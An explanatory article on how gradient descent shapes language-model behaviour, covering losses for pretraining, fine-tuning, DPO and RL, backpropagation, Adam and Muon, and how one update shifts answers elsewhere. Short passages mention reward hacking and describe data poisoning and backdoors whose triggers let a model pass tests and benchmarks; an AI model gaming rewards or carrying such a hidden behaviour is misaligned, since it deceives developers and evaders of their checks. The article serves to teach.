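# How gradient descent turns training data into model behaviour

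## Weights, training examples and loss

Developers use gradient descent to set the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The procedure measures the network's error on some examples, calculates how a small change in each number would alter that error, and moves every number slightly in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats these steps many thousands of times with further examples. The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy suggested the idea in 1847. In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced the statistical method behind its modern form, stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the error from a small random group of examples instead of the whole collection.

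Developers choose the training examples, the measure of error and the design of the network, rather than writing its behaviour down as rules. Training adjusts numbers in the network, called weights, and the network's behaviour follows from their final values. To understand how an example affects an answer, one has to know which weights change and which error drives the change.

### The model and its weights

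A model is a function that computes an output from an input. The developer fixes its architecture in advance, meaning the sequence of multiplications, additions and other operations that the function performs. Training changes only the weights, also called parameters, which are numbers used in those operations. For example, the straight line f(x) = w₁x + w₂ has two weights. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, it turns an input of 3 into 7; if w₁ is changed to 3, it gives 10. Architecture and weights together determine the output for every possible input. Large language models also have an architecture and weights, but they have far more weights. One of the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a release that includes the training data as well as the finished weights, has 375 billion weights.

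A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_\theta(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, x for the text so far and v for a candidate next token. The vocabulary can be large, with 155,136 tokens in the 8-billion-weight model of *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026). To produce text, a program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

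### What the loss measures

A training example is either an input paired with the output that training should move the model towards, or simply a passage of text. A passage needs no separate labels, because each token is the correct prediction from the tokens before it. *Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on their use in physics, calls next-token prediction self-supervised for this reason. If every word were one token, the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" would supply five predictions, from "capital" after "The" to "Paris" after "is". Developers often put a special start marker in front so that the model predicts the first word too.

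The loss is a number that says how far the model's output is from the output the training procedure asks for. For next-token prediction it is the cross-entropy, which reduces to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token:

$$\ell = -\ln p_\theta(\text{true next token} \mid \text{preceding tokens})$$

Suppose the model has read "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25. The loss is −ln 0.25 = 1.386. At a probability of 0.5 it falls to 0.693, at 0.99 to 0.010, and at 1 it would be zero. The loss has no upper limit as the probability approaches zero, and at 0.001 it is 6.908. Each halving of the probability adds 0.693, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. A model that spread its probability evenly over 155,136 tokens would have a loss of 11.95 on every prediction, which is roughly where training starts. Researchers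 also report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) uses it to describe how predictable a passage is to a model. A loss of 1.386 corresponds to a perplexity of 4, the same as an even guess among four tokens.

This formula uses only the probability of the true token. The loss would be 1.386 whether the remaining 0.75 went to "Lyon", "beautiful" or an insult. Training still pushes the wrong tokens down indirectly. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out that the probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the true token's probability lowers the total probability of the others.

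### The training objective and the loop

The training objective is the average loss over all N examples, and training is a search for weights that make it small:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta)$$

Averaging matters most when the training examples disagree. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer may want the model to know about the misconception but not to assert it half the time. Suppose the same question occurs many times in the training text, followed by the correct one-token answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the other half. A model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693. A model that gives the correct answer 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1 is more truthful, but its average loss is higher, at 1.204, because its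 loss is 0.105 on half the examples and 2.303 on the other half. In general, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, which *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) calls the empirical next-token distribution.

No one can solve for the best weights directly, so training approaches them through a loop of four steps:

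1. **Predict.** The model computes its output for a batch, the group of examples that share one update.
2. **Measure.** The program computes the loss on each example and averages over the batch.
3. **Compute the gradient.** An algorithm called backpropagation finds, for every weight, the slope that says how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly.
4. **Update.** A rule called the optimiser uses the slopes to change the weights by a small amount, and the next batch begins.

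This takes little code. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) walks through nanoGPT, a compact open training program. One line covers the first two steps. It gives the model a sequence of tokens and the same sequence shifted by one place, and the model returns its scores and the loss. One more command computes the gradient.

### What counts as data and loss at each stage

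Training a current language model takes several stages. Pretraining uses a very large body of text, and post-training then uses chosen answers, preferences or rewards. The four-step loop stays the same throughout, while the data and the loss change. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data for every stage of one family of models, so readers can see what proportion each stage uses.

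| Stage | Data for Olmo 3 Think | What the loss usually covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text | Every token |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 2.3 million prompts with answers | The tokens of the answer |
| Preference training | 200,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer | The contrast between the two answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Roughly 100,000 prompts and a way to score answers | The tokens the model itself generated, weighted by reward |

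Developers vary the sequence of training stages. Olmo 3 had two smaller rounds of text training between the stages in the first two rows, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar sequence that ends with distillation, in which a model learns to match the outputs of teacher models.

**Pretraining** applies the cross-entropy to each of the T tokens in a passage:

$$L_{\text{pre}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

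The symbol x_{<t} means all tokens before position t. A forum post, a court judgment and a page of spam all enter this sum in the same way. The resulting model continues text, which is different from answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A model at this point may well continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, which is a reasonable prediction because lists of questions are common in text.

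**Supervised fine-tuning** keeps the cross-entropy and changes the examples to prompts with model answers. Usually the developer also multiplies each token's term by a factor m, which is 1 for tokens of the answer and 0 for tokens of the prompt. In the form that *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) uses:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{j} m_j \ln p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

The prompt still matters because the probabilities of the answer depend on it. The zeros only exclude the probability of the prompt itself from the loss. For a conversation with several turns, Lambert describes scoring either every assistant reply or only the last one. If only the last is scored, the model reads the earlier replies but is not trained to produce them. Some fine-tuning runs also score the prompt. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* fine-tunes a model that fills in hidden tokens instead of writing from left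 to right, and it hides and scores tokens in both prompts and answers.

**Preference training** uses pairs: for a prompt x, a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r. One widely used loss is the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{p_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \ln\frac{p_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

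The reference probabilities p_ref come from a frozen copy of the model, normally its state before this stage. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since then. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how strongly the difference counts. At the first step the model is identical to its frozen copy, so the bracket is zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The loss falls as the chosen answer's probability rises relative to the rejected one's.

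The loss can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. With β = 1, if the log probability of the chosen answer rises by 1 and that of the rejected answer falls by 1, the bracket is 2 and the loss is 0.127. If the first falls by 1 and the second by 3, the bracket and the loss are the same. Lambert reports that both probabilities often fall in practice, with the rejected answer's falling further, and that the effect on other answers is not well understood.

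An older method trains a separate reward model on the same pairs. This network outputs one score r per answer, and its loss is −ln σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)). The next stage uses these scores as rewards.

**Reinforcement learning** starts from prompts alone. The model generates answers, and a reward model or an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a piece of code, gives each answer a reward. A basic version of the loss is

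$$L_{\text{RL}} = -A \sum_{t} \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where y is the answer the model produced and A, the advantage, says how its reward compares with a baseline. The sum is the same one as in fine-tuning. The difference is that the target text now comes from the model, and that a negative A reverses the direction, so that the update makes those tokens less likely. Unlike cross-entropy, the value of this loss is not a distance from a known right answer; its use lies in its slope, which points towards weights that earn more reward.

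*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) describes a run that uses the procedure without any human demonstrations. The model, which has 4 billion weights, controls a robot by writing code. In each iteration it attempts each of 16 tasks 8 times, and the program normalises the rewards within each group of 8 attempts. If two attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and six fail with 0, the usual normalisation (subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation) gives each success an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every token of a successful attempt gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so Ettinger and colleagues drop such groups from their batches.

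### What the loss leaves out

None of these formulas contains a term for what the developer wants. The developer's wishes affect training through the choice of texts, answers, pairs and rewards, and the loss scores the model against those choices even when they don't match the wishes. For the Olmo 3 Think preference pairs, for example, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen answers from a language model with 32 billion weights and the rejected ones from a model of the same family with 0.6 billion, so "chosen" means that the larger model wrote the answer. That is a sensible stand-in for quality, but when the smaller model happens to give the better answer, the loss still favours the worse one. Rewards are stand-ins too, and models can raise them in ways the developer did not intend, which is known as reward hacking.

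In the same project, the choice of loss mattered more than the text. Olmo 3 Think performed worse after further supervised fine-tuning on answers from the 32-billion-weight model. It improved when the team used that model's answers as the chosen answers in preference pairs, with much weaker answers as the rejected ones.

### Low loss and good behaviour

The training objective is the average loss over the training data, but people use the finished model on other inputs. A model could in principle reach a very low training loss by memorising its examples and still do badly on new sentences, which is called overfitting. Developers therefore compute a test loss on text they kept out of training. A low test loss is better evidence that the model will do well on new inputs, but only on those that resemble the training data. It also measures only prediction, so the model that answers a question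 about France with a question about Germany may still have a very low test loss.

For this reason developers also test behaviour directly. Ettinger and colleagues limited supervised fine-tuning to two passes over the data to avoid overfitting. To choose among the resulting versions of the model, they compared benchmark scores and then read the versions' answers to informal questions. They also removed post-training examples that shared too much wording with the benchmarks, since a model trained on the test questions can score well without being able to solve new ones.

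Tests of this kind catch only the failures that appear on the test inputs, and some people have reasons to create failures that the tests will miss. Data poisoning means adding examples to the training data to change the model's behaviour against its developer's wishes. A backdoor is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A model with a backdoor can therefore have a low loss and good benchmark scores on all inputs that lack the trigger.

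## How a loss becomes a change in the weights

The last two steps of the training loop compute the gradient, which has one slope for each weight, and use it to update the weights. For a model with only two weights, we can do both steps by hand.

### One step in a model with two weights

Suppose a model reads a request and gives the probability p that it complies:

$$p = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

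The input x₁ is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it is not. The input x₂ is 1 if the request contains a certain rare word and 0 if it does not. Each training example has a label y, which is 1 for "comply" and 0 for "refuse". The loss is the cross-entropy, which is −ln p for the label "comply" and −ln(1 − p) for the label "refuse". Both weights start at 0, so p starts at 0.5 for every request.

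Example A is a harmful request without the rare word, labelled "refuse": x = (1, 0) and y = 0. Its loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. A weight affects this loss only through the score z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and here the chain rule of calculus applies: the slope of the loss with respect to the weight is the slope of the loss with respect to z, multiplied by the slope of z with respect to the weight. For this loss the slope with respect to z simplifies to p − y, and the slope of z with respect to each weight is the matching input. The gradient is therefore

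$$\nabla \ell = (p-y)\,x = (0.5 - 0)\,(1, 0) = (0.5,\ 0)$$

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts the gradient from the weights after multiplying it by the learning rate η, the factor that sets how far the weights move:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

With a learning rate of 1 and A alone in the batch, the weights become (−0.5, 0). The probability of complying with A falls from 0.5 to 0.378, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474. The weight w₂ stays at 0 because A does not contain the rare word. The model also becomes less likely to comply with other harmful requests, since they use the same w₁.

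Multiplying the starting slope of 0.5 by the step length of 0.5 gives a predicted fall in loss of 0.25. The actual fall is 0.219, because the slope shrinks from 0.5 to 0.378 along the way. This gap widens as steps get longer, so the faster the slope changes, the smaller the learning rate has to be.

Language models follow the same pattern with more outputs. For next-token prediction, the slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is p − 1 if the token is the true one and p if it is not, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the true token is "Paris" and the model gives it a probability of 0.25 and "Lyon" 0.1, the slopes are −0.75 for "Paris" and +0.1 for "Lyon". Training raises the score of "Paris" and lowers every other token's score in proportion to the probability the model gave that token.

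### Backpropagation

A large network has many layers between a weight and the loss, so the chain of slopes is longer. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum a of the inputs and passes on h = max(0, a), and the output is p = σ(z) with z a weighted sum of the hidden values:

$$a_j = \sum_i W_{ji}x_i, \qquad h_j = \max(0, a_j), \qquad z = \sum_j v_j h_j$$

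Let the input be (1, 2), the first-layer weights (0.5, 0.25) for one hidden unit and (1, −0.25) for the other, and the second-layer weights v = (2, −2). The forward pass gives a = (1, 0.5), h = (1, 0.5), z = 1 and p = 0.731. With the label 0, the loss is 1.313.

Backpropagation then works from the loss towards the input:

1. The slope with respect to z is p − y = 0.731.
2. Each second-layer weight multiplies a hidden value, so its slope is 0.731 times that value. The result is (0.731, 0.366).
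3. Each hidden value reaches the loss through its second-layer weight, so its slope is 0.731 times that weight, or (1.462, −1.462). Both sums are positive, so max(0, a) has slope 1 and leaves these numbers unchanged. A negative sum would have made the slope zero.
4. Each first-layer weight multiplies an input. Its slope is the number from step 3 times that input, which gives (1.462, 2.924) for the first unit and (−1.462, −2.924) for the other.

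The program saves computation by reusing values. It computes 0.731 once for all six weights and 1.462 once for both weights of the first hidden unit. A deeper network only adds more rounds of steps 3 and 4.

Without the backward pass, finding the slopes would mean raising one weight slightly, running the model again, noting the change in the loss and repeating this for every other weight. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* would need 375 billion extra predictions for a single gradient. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, gives a proof that these extra predictions are unnecessary. The proof treats the calculation as a graph in which each operation passes its result along edges to later ones. The backward pass processes each edge once, with a fixed amount of work per edge. If the model takes T elementary operations, computing the loss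 and all the slopes together takes at most C·T operations, where the constant C does not depend on the number of weights. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) traces this observation to Phil Wolfe and uses its usual name, the cheap gradient principle.

Estimates of the constant vary. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts it below 6 and typically between 2 and 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives 4 to 5 as common. The difference depends partly on which operations one counts. For the matrix multiplications that take up most of a language model's computing time, the factor is about 3. The forward pass multiplies by each matrix once, and the backward pass needs two more multiplications of the same size, one for the slopes of the layer's inputs and one for the slopes of its weights.

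The main drawback of this procedure is how much memory it uses. Step 2 needed the hidden values from the forward pass, so a program has to store such values for every layer or recompute them. In the worst case, the storage grows in proportion to the number of operations.

Robbins and Monro proved in 1951 that a procedure using noisy measurements can converge on the right answer if its steps shrink at a suitable rate. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation as a way to train networks with hidden layers.

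### Why a batch is enough

Computing the exact gradient of the training objective would require a pass through the whole training set at every step, so SGD estimates it from a random batch. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible batches equals the exact gradient, though the estimate from any single batch will usually be somewhat off.

Suppose four examples give one weight slopes of 4, 2, 0 and −2, which average 1. The six possible batches of two have average slopes of 3, 2, 1, 1, 0 and −1, which also average 1. One of the six batches would move the weight in the wrong direction, but the others make up for it over time.

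Larger batches reduce the error in the gradient estimate, but with diminishing returns. The typical error falls with the square root of the batch size, so using four times as many examples only halves it. Developers still use very large batches, partly because thousands of processors can share the work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on two openly released models, describes batches that start small and grow to 94.4 million tokens for the larger model. At that size, the model's 33 trillion training tokens would supply about 350,000 updates, and the smaller batches at the start make the actual number somewhat higher.

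The two-weight example sums the losses over a batch, while large runs usually average them. Summing has the same effect as averaging with the learning rate multiplied by the batch size. In both cases the optimiser receives one slope per weight for the whole batch, and the contributions of individual examples can't be recovered from it.

### Momentum and Adam

Plain SGD uses only the current batch. Momentum keeps a running total m of past gradients and moves the weights along that total:

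$$m_t = \mu\, m_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, m_t$$

Here g is the batch gradient and μ is a constant such as 0.9. At that value, if a slope stays the same from batch to batch, the total builds up to 10 times the slope. If the slope alternates between +1 and −1, the total settles at about half the size of a single slope. Momentum therefore speeds up movement in consistent directions and damps the noise. It also spreads each batch's influence over later steps, so with μ = 0.95 a batch's gradient still counts for half its original value 13 or 14 steps later.

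Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014, adds a second running average v, of the squared slopes, and divides by its square root. For each weight separately it computes

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

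Both averages start at zero, and the two divisions in the second line correct for that. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.

At the first step the corrections cancel exactly. The corrected average of the slopes is g, the corrected average of the squares is g², and the weight changes by

$$-\eta\,\frac{g}{|g|+\varepsilon} \approx -\eta \cdot \text{sign}(g)$$

On Adam's first step, every weight whose slope is much larger than ε moves by about the learning rate, whatever the slope's size. With a learning rate of 1, the first step on example A moves w₁ from 0 to −1, where SGD would move it to −0.5, and the probability of complying falls to 0.269. If a developer multiplied the loss by 0.001, the slope would be 0.0005. SGD would then move w₁ by 0.0005, but Adam would still move it by about 1. Under both rules, w₂ stays at 0 because its slope is zero.

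In later steps, how far a weight moves depends on how consistent its slopes are. With β₁ = 0.9, a weight whose slope never changes keeps moving by about one learning rate per step, while a weight whose slope alternates in sign moves by about a twentieth of that.

Weights that rarely receive a slope behave differently. For example, the embedding of a rare token, which is the list of weights that represents the token at the model's input, gets a gradient only from batches in which the token occurs. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the values in *DeepSeek-V4*, a single slope after a very long run of zeros moves the weight by 0.45 learning rates at once. Momentum then carries it to a total of about 5.8 learning rates if no further slope arrives. Neither distance depends on the size of the slope. One occurrence of a rare feature can thus move its own weights further than a single step on a common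 feature would.

### Weight decay, clipping and schedules

**Weight decay** pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. AdamW, the variant of Adam that most developers use, applies the pull directly to the weights and keeps it out of the two running averages:

$$\theta_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

For most of its training run, the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model had a learning rate η of 0.00027 and a weight decay coefficient λ of 0.1, so weight decay removed 0.0027 per cent of each weight's value at every step. A weight that received no gradient would lose half its value in about 25,700 steps. A weight therefore stays large only if gradients from the training data keep counteracting the decay.

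**Gradient clipping** limits the damage from an unusual batch. If the gradient's length, ‖g‖, exceeds a threshold c, the program multiplies the gradient by c/‖g‖. With a threshold of 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). The direction stays the same, and every example in the batch loses the same proportion of its influence, which generally isn't true if the program clips each example's gradient separately before combining them. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) lists typical research settings, with a threshold of 1.0 and weight decay of 0.1. Clipping makes no difference to Adam's first step, because Adam cancels the gradient's scale. Later, it stops one huge gradient from dominating both of Adam's running averages and distorting the steps that follow.

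**Learning-rate schedules** change η during training. Both DeepSeek-V4 models began with a warm-up, which in the smaller one raised the rate steadily over 2,000 steps. The rate then stayed at its peak for most of the run and fell to a tenth of the peak near the end. Large steps move the weights a long way early in training, and smaller steps at the end let the noise from different batches average out. Developers disagree about when the rate should start to fall. According to *K2-Horizon*, the rate for its predecessor, the model described in *K2-V2* (2025), fell along a cosine curve from the start. The same team held the rate at its peak throughout pretraining for every K2-Horizon model except the smallest.

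Even with these measures, training a large model can produce loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. The K2-V2 team let training continue through narrow spikes, but after a cluster of wide ones it went back to an earlier copy of the weights, undoing the updates made since. Most K2-V2 spikes came in the first 40 per cent of training, compared with only 52 per cent of those in the 32-billion-weight K2-Horizon model, its closest counterpart. The longer period at the peak learning rate may be one reason, though the runs also differed in other ways. The K2-Horizon team found the length of the gradient of little use for predicting spikes. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that going back to an earlier copy helped only temporarily. The DeepSeek team traced the spikes to extreme values in the layers that send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Two changes to those layers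 stopped the spikes, though the team could not fully explain why.

### Muon and the optimisers of large language models

Adam and its variants dominated the training of neural networks in 2023. Several of the largest openly released models of 2025 and 2026 were instead trained with Muon for most of their weights.

Adam treats the weights as a long list of separate numbers. Muon uses the fact that most of them form matrices, tables of numbers that turn one layer's values into the next layer's. It keeps a momentum matrix M, which can be broken down into a set of directions, each with a strength called a singular value. This is written M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths and U and V hold the directions. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, which keeps every direction and sets all the strengths to 1.

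A two-by-two case shows how this differs from the other rules. Suppose the first gradient for a matrix of weights is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

SGD moves the weights in proportion to G itself. Adam's first step moves all four by the same amount, in proportion to a matrix of ones. Muon finds two directions in G. One changes both outputs together and has strength 1.9, and the other changes them in opposite ways and has strength 0.1. After Muon gives both the same strength, the update is

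$$UV^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weaker direction now counts as much as one that was 19 times stronger. Adam equalises how far individual weights move, which in this case removes the weaker direction altogether.

Computing the singular values exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates the result with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, called the Newton–Schulz iteration. Each round in *DeepSeek-V4* changes a singular value s to as + bs³ + cs⁵. The first eight rounds use a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, which more than triples very small values but does not settle at 1. Two final rounds with 2, −1.5 and 0.5 bring the values to 1. The program then multiplies the update by 0.18 times the square root of the matrix's longer side. This makes the typical change to a weight 0.18 times the learning rate, close to the typical change under Adam, so developers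 can reuse learning rates tuned for AdamW. *MuonAll* (2025) reports that Liu and colleagues relied on this kind of rescaling and on weight decay when they scaled Muon up to large language models in 2025.

Muon does not replace Adam everywhere. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that equalising directions makes no sense for weights that form a simple list, such as the scaling factors in normalisation layers. It adds that standard practice also uses Adam for the embeddings and the output layer. DeepSeek followed that practice in *DeepSeek-V4* but departed from it in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its report on a later model with 552 billion weights in its main network.

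| Report | Most weight matrices | Embeddings and output layer | Normalisation weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Muon | AdamW | AdamW |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Muon, applied per attention head to some | Momentum with balanced rows and columns | AdamW |

The new update rule for the embeddings saves memory. Adam stores two running averages for every weight, and the later model has a further 196 billion weights in lookup tables. The new rule stores only one average. It also rescales the rows and columns of the update until they all have roughly the same typical size. Each row of the embedding table belongs to one token, so the update for a rare token is about as large as the update for a common one, unless its row is so close to zero that the program skips it.

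The "attention heads" in the table are the parts of a language model that score how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. A model has many heads, and their weights sit side by side in one large matrix. The original Muon equalises directions across the whole matrix, while the head-wise version handles each head separately. DeepSeek reports better results from the head-wise version, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026 that its 2.8-trillion-weight Kimi K3 uses it too. *When and Why Grouping Attention Heads Accelerates Muon Optimization* (2026) treats the number of heads per group as a setting to tune, since splitting the matrix has a drawback as well as a benefit.

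*Kimi K2* (2025), the report on an earlier model with about a trillion weights, cites the team's previous experiments, in which Muon substantially outperformed AdamW with the same model size, data and computing budget. The main difficulty with Muon appeared in a medium-sized test, where the scores inside the attention heads grew past 1,000, a level that often leads to loss spikes. The team therefore added a step after each update that shrinks the weights behind a head's highest score, S, if S exceeds 100. In a standard attention head, this step multiplies both matrices that produce the score by √(100/S), so a score of 400 would halve each matrix and bring the score back to 100. The step changes the weights without using any slope of the loss. The model then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

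Muon's advantage looks smaller after pretraining. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that Muon's final loss on held-out data was equal to or just below AdamW's on every dataset. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that Muon stayed stable with larger steps than AdamW, but that tuning AdamW narrowed the difference. The strongest results for Muon come from developers who had already chosen it. All of these reports concern openly released models, so they don't show which optimisers OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use.

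### Real step sizes and the edge of stability

The usual picture of gradient descent as a ball rolling smoothly downhill is accurate for extremely small steps, but real learning rates are often too large for it to hold.

The simplest case is a valley with loss ½sw², where s is the curvature. The slope is sw, so one step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηs. With η = 0.1 and s = 5, the factor is 0.5 and w moves steadily towards the bottom. At s = 19 the factor is −0.9, so w jumps across the bottom at each step but still gets closer to it. At s = 21 the factor is −1.1, and every jump is longer than the last. Gradient descent is stable here only if the curvature is below 2/η, which is 20. In the two-weight example, the curvature is at most 0.25 for example A and at most 0.5 for a harmful request that also contains the rare word. The limit there is 2, so the first step is well inside the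 stable range.

A neural network's loss has a different curvature in each direction, and researchers call the largest one the sharpness. In many experiments that compute the gradient from the whole dataset, the sharpness rises to the limit of about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there without training diverging. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) defines the edge of stability as this behaviour. The weights bounce back and forth along the sharpest directions, and the loss can rise in single steps while it falls over longer periods.

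The bouncing corrects itself. If the weights jump a distance a to either side of a valley floor, their average loss is about ½sa² higher than the loss on the floor. Moving along the valley to a place where the sharpness s is smaller reduces this extra loss, so the updates drift towards flatter regions. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) summarises earlier findings as showing that the part of the gradient in the sharpest directions reduces the sharpness but does not help lower the loss.

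*Rod Flow* (2026) illustrates the effect with the loss √(1 + x²y²), whose minimum value is 1, reached wherever x or y is zero. Along the line y = 0, the sharpness is x². With a learning rate of 0.5, the limit on sharpness is 4, so gradient descent can settle on that line only where x is between −2 and 2. If it starts near x = 2.2 and slightly off the line, it bounces back and forth across the line until x is small enough for it to settle. With infinitely small steps, descent from the same point would stop close to x = 2.2. Both paths end with the same loss but different weights, solely because of the learning rate.

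Researchers have tried to replace the smooth picture with one that includes this drift. Central flow, which Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, follows the average path between the bounces. It behaves like smooth descent kept out of regions where the sharpness exceeds 2/η. *Edge Flow* (2026) also models how the size of the bounces changes over time. In tests on a network of a type used for images, both methods closely matched the loss of real gradient descent. The fixed limit of 2/η is approximate, because once several directions reach the edge, the real sharpness settles somewhat above it.

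These calculations apply most directly to plain gradient descent on the full dataset. Language-model training uses random batches, which add noise, and Adam and Muon rescale the steps, which changes the relevant curvature. The exact limit of 2/η therefore does not apply to a run like DeepSeek's. To a first approximation, a small gradient step lowers the loss on its own batch, but at practical learning rates the curvature can cancel that reduction. The size of the steps also helps determine which weights training ends with.

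## How one update changes answers to other inputs

A gradient step lowers the loss on its batch by changing weights that the model also uses for every other input, so training a model to refuse one request changes how it answers other requests. For small steps, a formula gives the size and direction of the change.

### The first-order formula

Call the training example u and the other input o. For a model with a single score z, like the two-weight model above, the derivation has three steps:

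1. SGD moves the weights by Δθ = −η∇ℓ_u, where ℓ_u is the loss on u.
2. The weights affect that loss only through the score z_u, so the chain rule gives ∇ℓ_u = (∂ℓ_u/∂z_u) ∇z_u.
3. If the weights move a little, the score at o changes by about ∇z_o · Δθ.

Putting the three together gives

$$\Delta z_o \approx -\eta\,\frac{\partial \ell_u}{\partial z_u}\,K(o,u), \qquad K(o,u) = \nabla z_o \cdot \nabla z_u$$

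The dot product K is the tangent kernel, computed by multiplying the two slopes for each weight and adding the results. K is large and positive when the same changes in the weights would raise both scores. When K is negative, raising one score lowers the other, and when it is zero, the step leaves o unchanged to first order.

In the two-weight model, the gradient of the score is the input itself, so the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs. Example A, the harmful request without the rare word, has input (1, 0) and a loss slope of 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, the formula gives these changes for two inputs outside the batch:

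- For a harmful request that contains the rare word, (1, 1), the kernel is 1 and the score falls by 0.5, as much as for A itself.
- For a harmless request that contains the rare word, (0, 1), the kernel is 0 and nothing changes.

Both values are exact because the score is linear in the weights. If the developer had instead trained the model to refuse (1, 1), the weights would have moved to (−0.5, −0.5). The score of the harmless request (0, 1) would also have fallen by 0.5, only because it shares a word with a harmful one.

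In a network with hidden units, the kernel depends on the current weights, so the formula is only approximate. Training the six-weight network from the backpropagation example on the input (1, 2) with label 0 also changes its score for the input (1, 0). The kernel between the two inputs is 9. With a learning rate of 0.01, the formula predicts a change of −0.0658 in that score, and the actual change is −0.0657. With a learning rate of 1, it predicts −6.58, but the actual change is −4.82 because the step is so large that one hidden unit switches off for (1, 0).

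The effect on other inputs also depends on the optimiser. Step 3 holds for any small change in the weights, but step 1 assumes plain SGD. Adam's first step on A moves w₁ by 1, so the score of (1, 1) falls by 1 instead of 0.5.

### Three factors in a language model

A language model has one score per token in its vocabulary, so the single slope and the single kernel value become a list and a table. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, used this version to study how fine-tuning on one answer changes the probability of others. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives it in full:

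$$\Delta \ln p(\cdot \mid o) \approx -\eta\; A(o)\; K(o,u)\; G(u)$$

**The gap, G,** is the list of loss slopes at u, which are p − 1 for the true token and p for the others, as before. If the model already predicts the true token with near certainty, the gap is close to zero, and training on u barely changes the model's output on any input.

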